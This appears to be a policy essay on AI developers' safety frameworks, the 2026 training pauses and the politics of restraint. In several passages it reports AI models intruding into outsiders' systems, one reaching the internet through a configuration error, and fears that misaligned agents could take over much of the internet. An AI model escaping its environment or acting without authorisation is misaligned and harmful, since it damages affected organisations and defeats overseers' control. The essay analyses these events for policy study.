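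Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved some of the more demanding ones it had planned, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It said it could not promise to follow those recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the rest went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. A developer that paused alone would therefore receive the lone co-operator's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The policy concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic withdrew the pledge before anything had forced it to pause.

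Anthropic also cited a political climate that had turned against regulation and the limits of its tests, which often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. That uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old policy had put Anthropic under great pressure to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding otherwise could have brought the company to a halt. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A pledge to pause may still weaken the tests meant to trigger the pause, at least when the company that makes the pledge also runs the tests.

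The remaining commitments are conditional. The two that require delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet match their safeguards.

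Neither commitment covers the situation Anthropic says it fears, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The second commitment depends on strong evidence of what all competitors are doing, not what they promise, so a single reckless or secretive rival can release Anthropic from it. The commitment to delay when far ahead is more useful because it doesn't require other developers to act, but it binds Anthropic only when the company has the least to lose by delaying.

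The pledge always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since 2026, the exception has been the default, and Anthropic promises the stronger measures only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

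Many outsiders nevertheless believed that the pledge was binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied in the LessWrong comments that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the pledge was binding. If other developers believed this too, they were basing their own pace of development on a weaker promise than they thought.

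Similar exceptions exist elsewhere. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 says that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first confirm that the danger has really changed and must announce the adjustment. One of Google DeepMind's examples of adequate security is security that matches what others apply to similar models. Meta promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, and a model might not count as unique if a rival already sells one just as dangerous. (OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons avoids this problem, because it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021.)

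So the exception for rivals' conduct has spread among the leading developers along with the promises it qualifies. Each company has a sensible reason for its exception, but together the exceptions mean that one developer's lapse can excuse another's, as in a threshold model where developers abandon restraint rather than adopt it. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's new version as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They are less worried about the lost pledge itself, since they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

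### Drift or learning?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) see a pattern among AI developers that has come before disasters in other industries. An organisation normalises deviance when it breaks a safety rule, nothing happens, and it comes to treat the breach as normal. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had seen the seals erode on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

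The paper names four causes and finds signs of each among AI developers. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Every release that passes without catastrophe seems to justify the next. Warnings from safety staff may not reach the executives who decide. And outside oversight is weak, since developers write, test and enforce their own safety frameworks. Similarly, Boeing's employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. If this is right, a developer could follow its framework fully and still become steadily less safe, because the framework itself would gradually weaken.

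Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual and say they have no proof. They chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also admit that weaker frameworks could equally mean that organisations are learning. A company that writes rules for AI systems that don't exist yet will get some of them wrong and should correct them.

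Williams and Freund make a similar case for Anthropic, arguing that it could have kept its pledge only by falling behind or by using the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They think it was better to drop the pledge openly and offer something else. The new policy requires a public report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. It also allows Anthropic to say that the risk from the whole industry is too high while continuing to develop models itself. But Anthropic still largely judges itself, and reporting an unacceptable risk will not reduce it.

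Barkett and colleagues suggest telling the two explanations apart by looking at later revisions. Policies should change in response to new information about safety if developers are learning, and loosen in response to competition if deviance is becoming normal. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, so a rough version of this test is possible.

Some changes to Anthropic's policy look like drift. After missing its three-month testing deadline by three days, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, saying that hurried tests were worse tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 protections, it decided that their security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders, saying that the relevant dangers did not depend on insiders stealing a model. These safety reasons are plausible, but they came from the company that benefited from the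 looser rules. Other changes made the policy stricter. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

The February 2026 revision fits the drift explanation better, since Anthropic itself cited competition, but the test is less decisive here than it seems. Rivals' plans to release equally dangerous models are also relevant to safety, because they change how much danger one company's pause would prevent. A company could therefore revise its policy when a competitor moved ahead whether it was honestly learning or rationalising. A better test would be whether a company tightened its policy again once its rivals became more careful, as Anthropic should under its new commitments.

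One change in that revision is hard to explain as learning. Anthropic removed its policy's references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing, and gave no reason. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer thought such operations were likely to cause a catastrophe. Two months later, Claude made the first of its known intrusions into outsiders' systems.

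## Did the training pauses of 2026 spread from one developer to another?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training, Anthropic stopped some of its own and then put off its next model, and Meta delayed a release. These pauses began five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. One company's pause may have led to the next, but the companies may all have been reacting to the same events, or each may have been dealing with its own problems.

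### What stopped and what continued

Anthropic took the first step on 4 June, when it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The technology blog Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's pledge that month as applying only if every rival did the same, so any rival could have released Anthropic from it by refusing. The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone, but it was the first of the two to announce a pause.

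Most of the pauses affected one of two stages of training. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, gives a model its basic abilities. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. During this later stage, the model often has tools that can reach other computers, so there are more opportunities for an intrusion.

| Made public | Developer | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length |
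|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | Nothing | Everything | AI may improve too fast for people to control | None |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research, products | The Hugging Face intrusion; a new model's possible hacking ability | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some hacking tests, riskier training environments, new product features | Other training | Intrusions by Claude | Several weeks for the training environments |
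| 15 September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not stated | Safety and security | Not stated |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days, to 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | Unauthorised behaviour | Indefinite |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | Smaller-scale research | Theft of model weights; on 30 November, also alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
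| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some frontier models | Models already released | Weak detection of misuse | Until detection improves |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop more capable ones | Safety and security work | AI speeding up its own development | 14 days per model |

OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. Right after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed this work case by case and let some of it resume under new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning as a separate step, taken to secure research environments and extend monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training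 runs, other research and work on products continued.

Anthropic's August measures affected its products more. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned its pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

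OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published several other weaknesses they had found in a separate review. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

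Developers kept releasing models in the same months. On 3 September OpenAI began supplying customers with GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability had helped prompt the August pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before that pause ended. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Washington Post had already reported, as cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models despite the public calls to slow down.

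### Were developers copying each other?

If one developer copied another's pause, we would expect it to have acted after the first pause became public, stopped similar work, and mentioned either the other company or a standard that both were expected to meet. The two August announcements come closest to this pattern. Anthropic published its measures 13 days after OpenAI, and both companies had stopped some reinforcement learning. Anthropic was also under some pressure to follow. On 14 August, an AI analyst said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it would be notable if everyone except Anthropic, one of the leaders, slowed down.

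But companies don't necessarily announce decisions in the order they make them. Anthropic's riskier training environments were off for several weeks, so it may have stopped using them before OpenAI announced anything. Anthropic had also disclosed its own intrusions on 30 July, which gave it a reason to stop regardless of what OpenAI did. In its August post, OpenAI cited its own incident and models, not a rival's conduct.

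The September pause is harder to explain as part of a chain of pauses. No other developer is known to have stopped training in response. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's pause was public, so the release is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was willing to follow. Google, however, announced Gemini 4 Argon several days after the news came out.

Anthropic delayed pretraining soon enough after OpenAI's September pause that it could have been responding to it. But the delay affected a different stage of training and had a different motive. OpenAI had paused because a model had got out, while the first reason Anthropic gave was the danger that someone would steal the model's weights.

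On 30 November the order reversed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay setting out the delay and the 14-day rule, and within hours OpenAI published a post on keeping people in control of AI. The post proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence but did not announce a new pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) presents it as a response to Amodei. That may overstate how much OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made much the same argument in early November, and companies seldom write such posts in a few hours.

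OpenAI's post also gives a reason copying would be difficult. The company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. A developer can only imitate restraint it knows about, which in practice means whatever its rivals announce.

Amodei believes imitation works more slowly, through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic's November measures would take months to influence anyone, so the lack of imitators in early December is weak evidence that there will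 be none.

### Did the same shock stop them all?

Several developers could have paused in response to the summer's intrusions rather than to each other's pauses. In that case, we would expect the pauses to cluster soon after 21 July, when OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. We would also expect them to affect mostly hacking tests and training with tools, and the companies to cite the intrusions as a reason. Some developers whose own models had not misbehaved should also have paused as a precaution.

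The August pauses fit most of these predictions. Meta's delay fits them less closely. The company had disclosed an intrusion by one of its models in early August, but its stated reason for the delay, safety and security, is too general to show whether the intrusion caused it. When Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in mid-September, he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

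Google is not known to have paused any training, though it may have tightened its testing privately. It disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and it did so only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Twelve days later it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Neither xAI nor any of the five Chinese developers is known to have paused training. The shock therefore visibly stopped only some of the developers whose own models had caused trouble.

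It also doesn't explain the pretraining delay, if Anthropic's account is accurate. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The company said it was holding itself to a higher standard. By then the public had been arguing about rogue agents for four months, so the incidents may have mattered indirectly.

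### Was each company managing its own risks?

If each company was only managing its own risks, it should have stopped when it found a fault in its own systems, paused only the affected work, and restarted once satisfied with the repairs, whatever its rivals were doing. OpenAI's September pause followed this pattern almost exactly. It stopped after an incident of its own and restarted after making repairs, in a week when two competitors had new models to show. Its August pause also came close to what its safety framework already required for models with "Critical" capabilities. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have such capabilities in hacking. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour.

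Anthropic's delay also fits, although the risk was partly commercial. Stolen weights could help an attacker do harm, but they are also the company's most valuable property. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters to protect both the weights and its underlying technology, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. A company that cared only about its trade secrets might have taken similar steps.

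Other private motives are possible. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), written the day after OpenAI's August announcement, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler lists some that cynics might suggest. The companies might want to keep smaller rivals out or cut spending before selling shares to the public, or they might have run short of computing power. He thinks they may also have been frightened by what they saw in their models. The published record doesn't rule out any of these.

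The explanation that each developer paused to manage its own risks is hard to disprove, because a company can describe almost any decision that way. Evidence that a developer satisfied with its own safeguards had paused because a rival did would count against it. No such case is known from 2026, so this explanation, combined with the summer's shock, fits the pauses best of the three.

OpenAI did influence Anthropic in a less direct way. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its old test runs and found intrusions of its own, which gave it reasons to stop some of its work. Anthropic learned from OpenAI mainly that such intrusions could happen, and less that a responsible company was expected to pause.

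### What did Anthropic give up?

A delay is stronger evidence of restraint if the company loses something by it. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act on its mission. His main example is the model Mythos. In October he wrote that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

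That cost is hard to measure. Investors valued Anthropic at around $380 billion when it announced in April that it would not release Mythos to the public. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought the decision could pay off in the long run. By early December the company was worth around $1.3 trillion, though it might have grown faster if it had sold Mythos earlier. Revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes that quarter's difficulties largely to models that customers disliked and strong competition from Astra.

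Amodei calls the new six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, which gives his argument some support. At that speed, six weeks of lost progress would equal about twelve weeks at the old speed. The actual loss should be smaller, because smaller-scale research continues and Amodei concedes that this will recover part of the time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. This takes staff time away from its work on capabilities, though Anthropic used some of that time to fix 18,000 security flaws that it would have wanted to fix anyway.

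Tech Trenches argues that the delay did Anthropic little harm. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic still released the models it could sell that autumn. It had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Five weeks later, with the shares on sale, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct.

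The prospectus both helps and hurts Anthropic's case. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company did delay something. Anthropic also warned buyers that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A company selling shares has little reason to invent such a warning, but it is weak evidence of how much pausing would hurt the company, because it was one of many in about 94 pages of risks. Despite NDTV's headline, the delay did not interrupt any training, since Anthropic filed the prospectus in October and had not planned to start the delayed training until November.

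The stock market is little help in estimating the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay appeared, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but funds that track a major share index had to buy them that day. Even if the essay caused some of the rise, investors may have been pleased to learn that the delay was no longer than six weeks.

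The 14-day rule is probably a smaller sacrifice than the delay. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making AI more capable. Researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were released about seven weeks apart. If frontier models kept arriving at that rate, researchers would use the older one for two weeks in every seven. Amodei thinks the law should require a much longer wait, and calls Anthropic's version an experiment that the company may extend. Anthropic could also evade the rule, because it decides which research counts as safety work and nobody outside the company is known to be checking.

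The hold on general releases is harder to judge. Anthropic began it some time before the essay, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays in launching models "costly". But a company can still benefit from using an unreleased model internally. Anthropic's August risk report described a stronger model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, which is a more serious restraint because it gives up that benefit too.

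OpenAI has published more detail about some of the resources it has used for monitoring and security. In August it estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These figures also come from the company, but they are specific enough for an outside evaluator to check.

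### How much of a cascade was there?

Two of the ten frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are known to have paused or postponed training for safety or security. If delaying a product counts as much as stopping training, Meta brings the total to three, close to the one-third share at which Finnemore and Sikkink would start looking for a tipping point. The pauses were also temporary, and OpenAI had ended both of its pauses before Anthropic's pretraining delay began.

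In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader stops while the follower catches up, so developers that take turns stopping may still be cooperating. But OpenAI and Anthropic tied the length of their pauses to their own safeguards, not to each other's position. Their pauses look more like separate decisions to fix their own problems than like compliance with a shared rule.

Less demanding kinds of restraint spread further. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI and Google began with limited access to Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in September. OpenAI and Google may have been imitating Anthropic, but by August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, which gave all three companies another reason to be careful. In the clearest case of one company following another, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to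 admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.

The companies also came to use the same word, "pacing". OpenAI used it in the title of its August post, and Amodei built his two essays around it. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing. Norm entrepreneurs often begin by renaming an issue, so the word may matter later. For now, its meaning is broad, ranging from an 11-day repair to a law that has not been enacted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

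Expectations may also have begun to change. When Zuckerberg played down the need for an industry-wide slowdown, he pointed to Meta's own delay, as though he expected people to ask what his company had held back. But Google does not appear to have had to justify training through the autumn, as it would have if pausing were a norm. So the events of 2026 belong, at most, to the stage at which a norm emerges. Better evidence could come after January, when Anthropic must decide whether to start pretraining or wait longer. If a rival with no incident of its own then delayed a training run and cited Anthropic's example, that would be the first known case of a pause spreading.

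## Who promotes restraint among AI developers, and who opposes it?

The best-known campaigners for earlier norms of restraint, such as Henry Dunant and the groups that led the landmine campaign, did not make or sell weapons. Finnemore thinks this helped them because few people suspected them of a hidden agenda. In AI, many of the most prominent advocates of restraint run or work for the companies they want to restrain. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was also winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

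### Company heads

The heads of the leading developers have warned about AI for years. In 2023 Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as TIME reported. The statement didn't commit them to any action, and all three continued developing AI.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what a group of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments then seek an understanding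 with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other developers. Within a day, Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column hostile to both companies. Elon Musk also welcomed the plan.

Company heads, unlike campaigners, can order their own companies to stop, but they have done so less often than they have endorsed rules for everyone. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported Hassabis's call for an international body to set standards for new models. Such support requires little of their companies until the body exists.

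The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the company heads are sincere, but that this does not make them likely to hold back. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on Kevin Roose's forthcoming history of the industry, in which Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Each therefore thinks he would serve the world best by winning. If Cowen is right, these men worry about safety but worry more about losing to one another, and a warning from one gives the others another reason to hurry.

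### The race to the top

Amodei's own theory of how restraint spreads, which he calls a race to the top, is more hopeful. It begins when one developer adopts a responsible practice and some job candidates choose that developer because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have, those companies take an interest in the practice and may adopt it, because they want the same researchers. Customers can apply similar pressure by buying from the more careful company, and journalists by writing about it. Nobody has to organise this, and Amodei compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques that a careful developer publishes.

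In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, holding back becomes the better choice if restraint brings in recruits and customers worth more than the 1 point a developer gains by racing. A practice that takes little effort, such as publishing a safety policy, could easily meet that condition, but a year's pause probably could not, because the recruits gained would rarely make up for the delay. The pressure should also fade as more developers adopt a practice, since candidates can't use it to choose between employers once all of them have adopted it.

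Amodei gives no figures and calls the practice only "X", so outsiders have to look for their own examples. Safety frameworks are one candidate, though Anthropic's rivals may have taken that idea from METR. Altman's promise on embedded evaluators is a clearer case of copying. But a day is too short for recruits to have carried the message, so Altman was more likely responding to publicity or to his own staff. Anthropic itself moved away from restraint in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that careless rivals would otherwise set the pace.

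Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A careful developer has more influence over the others if it leads the field, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Critics of Anthropic reply that its rivals are drawn into competing on both safety and capability, and probably on capability first. A company that loses customers to a better model has to improve its own within months, whereas one that loses a few job candidates over a safety practice can wait. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but testing that belief would require knowing how fast and how carefully the others would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

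### Employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

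The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was skilful, because people could sign even if they doubted that it was time to slow down. The letter also avoided the word "pause" and a full description of the dangers. This wording attracted many signatures, but they show support only for being able to slow AI development, which is weaker than support for slowing it.

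The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* on the day the letter appeared. It had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. All other employers combined, including Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines, accounted for the remaining 18, so very few signers can have worked for xAI or the five Chinese developers. The total reached 1,224 the next day, and Willison later gave it as 1,324.

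Company leaders also signed the letter, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it, while Meta declined to comment and Google had not responded when Gold's report appeared. An earlier letter was riskier to sign. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, and six withheld their names, The Hill reported. The later letter blamed competition rather than the signers' employers, which probably helps explain why almost a hundred times as many people signed it.

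John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge". Many employees may have had the same worry without knowing how many colleagues shared it. In a threshold model, some people act only after enough others have, so they need this information. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved, which the letter did not ask them to do.

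Leaving a job is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed in July, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". His post drew 165 million views, according to Townhall, and within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. On 11 September Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams, published his own explanation. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race": if the companies stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they go on, they may take part in enormous harm.

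Amodei published his essay the next day. The timing suggests that the resignations added to the pressure on him, but he did not give them as a reason, and he had signed the employees' letter weeks earlier.

Townhall's column suggests that Coxon had help. According to the column, he had worked at Anthropic for four months at most, the Wall Street Journal published his story 18 minutes before he did, and the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund connected to Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Even if all this is accurate, it is weak evidence of a plot to benefit Anthropic. Campaigners usually arrange publicity and need donors, as the suffragists did. Coxon's accusation also came shortly before Anthropic was due to offer its shares, and the company expected to tell investors that a public backlash against AI was a risk.

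The resignations also complicate the theory of a race to the top, which depends on people who care about safety being willing to choose one employer over another. Coxon and Benton showed that some will give up a job for their beliefs, but they left the company that is supposed to attract such people. Researchers who favour restraint may also be concentrated at Anthropic, which supplied nearly half of the letter's first signers, leaving fewer to argue for restraint inside its rivals.

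### Outside scientists and evaluators

People outside the companies look most like the campaigners Finnemore and Sikkink studied. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right.

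So far the outsiders have had more success getting developers to accept checks than getting them to pause development. METR's idea of a safety framework spread to twelve companies. But Amodei says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He still considers a full pause neither possible nor desirable.

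Evaluators such as METR can influence developers by publishing what they find, but they need the developers to give them access. The more closely they work with developers, the less they resemble Dunant. Karpf points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If embedded evaluators earn that much, he argues, the money will come from funders who are also invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. The comparison is harsh, since evaluators have already published embarrassing findings about OpenAI, but higher pay alone would not remove the conflict of interest he describes.

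### Governments

American developers need their government's help because an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, a problem that earlier campaigners did not have. Amodei therefore wants the government to take part in the developers' discussions or at least permit them.

The American government has both opposed and promoted restraint. President Trump rejected even a voluntary 90-day preview of new models, then signed the White House Accord. Two weeks before the signing, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called him a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the answer to Anthropic and OpenAI. The government also buys AI for its armed forces, including for uses that a norm might restrain, so it could enforce the norm but has its own reasons to want exceptions.

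Other officials could act without a new law. Karpf cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for the harm their products do. Stricter enforcement would change what developers earn by racing, even if none of them came to believe racing was wrong.

### The case against the promoters

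David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief adviser on AI and now helps lead his council of science advisers, is the most persistent critic of those who promote restraint. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when policy comes to serve a regulated industry instead of the public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

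Sacks's economic argument, as Fortune (2026) summarises it, is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Much of the cost of an audit does not depend on a company's size. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half at a company with $20 million. Townhall adds that liability for harm would be fairer, because it grows with the harm a product does, and criticises Amodei's essay for not mentioning it.

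The argument is strongest against a licensing system, in which a company needs approval before it can release a model. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which oversaw American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier. Fortune replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This only partly answers the objection, because air travel also grew under the board while new competitors stayed out. But the board controlled routes and fares, which safety inspections do not. Lawmakers could also limit the rules to companies that train the largest models. Start-ups would then avoid the cost of compliance until they became serious challengers, when they would face it all at once. Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, could already afford that cost and would have more to fear from limits on open-weight models.

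On 13 September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI, which were promoting restraint, to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. He argued that the two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said they already had good commercial reasons to slow down, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits. If they made their preferred regulations a condition of slowing down, he would conclude that they had only wanted the regulations.

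This is a fair demand to make of a leader, but it ignores the problem the employees described. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among the developers that none of them could risk slowing down alone. Sacks answered that the two companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence, but in the same post he told them to stop asking for antitrust exemptions to form a cartel. They can hardly do both without the government's help.

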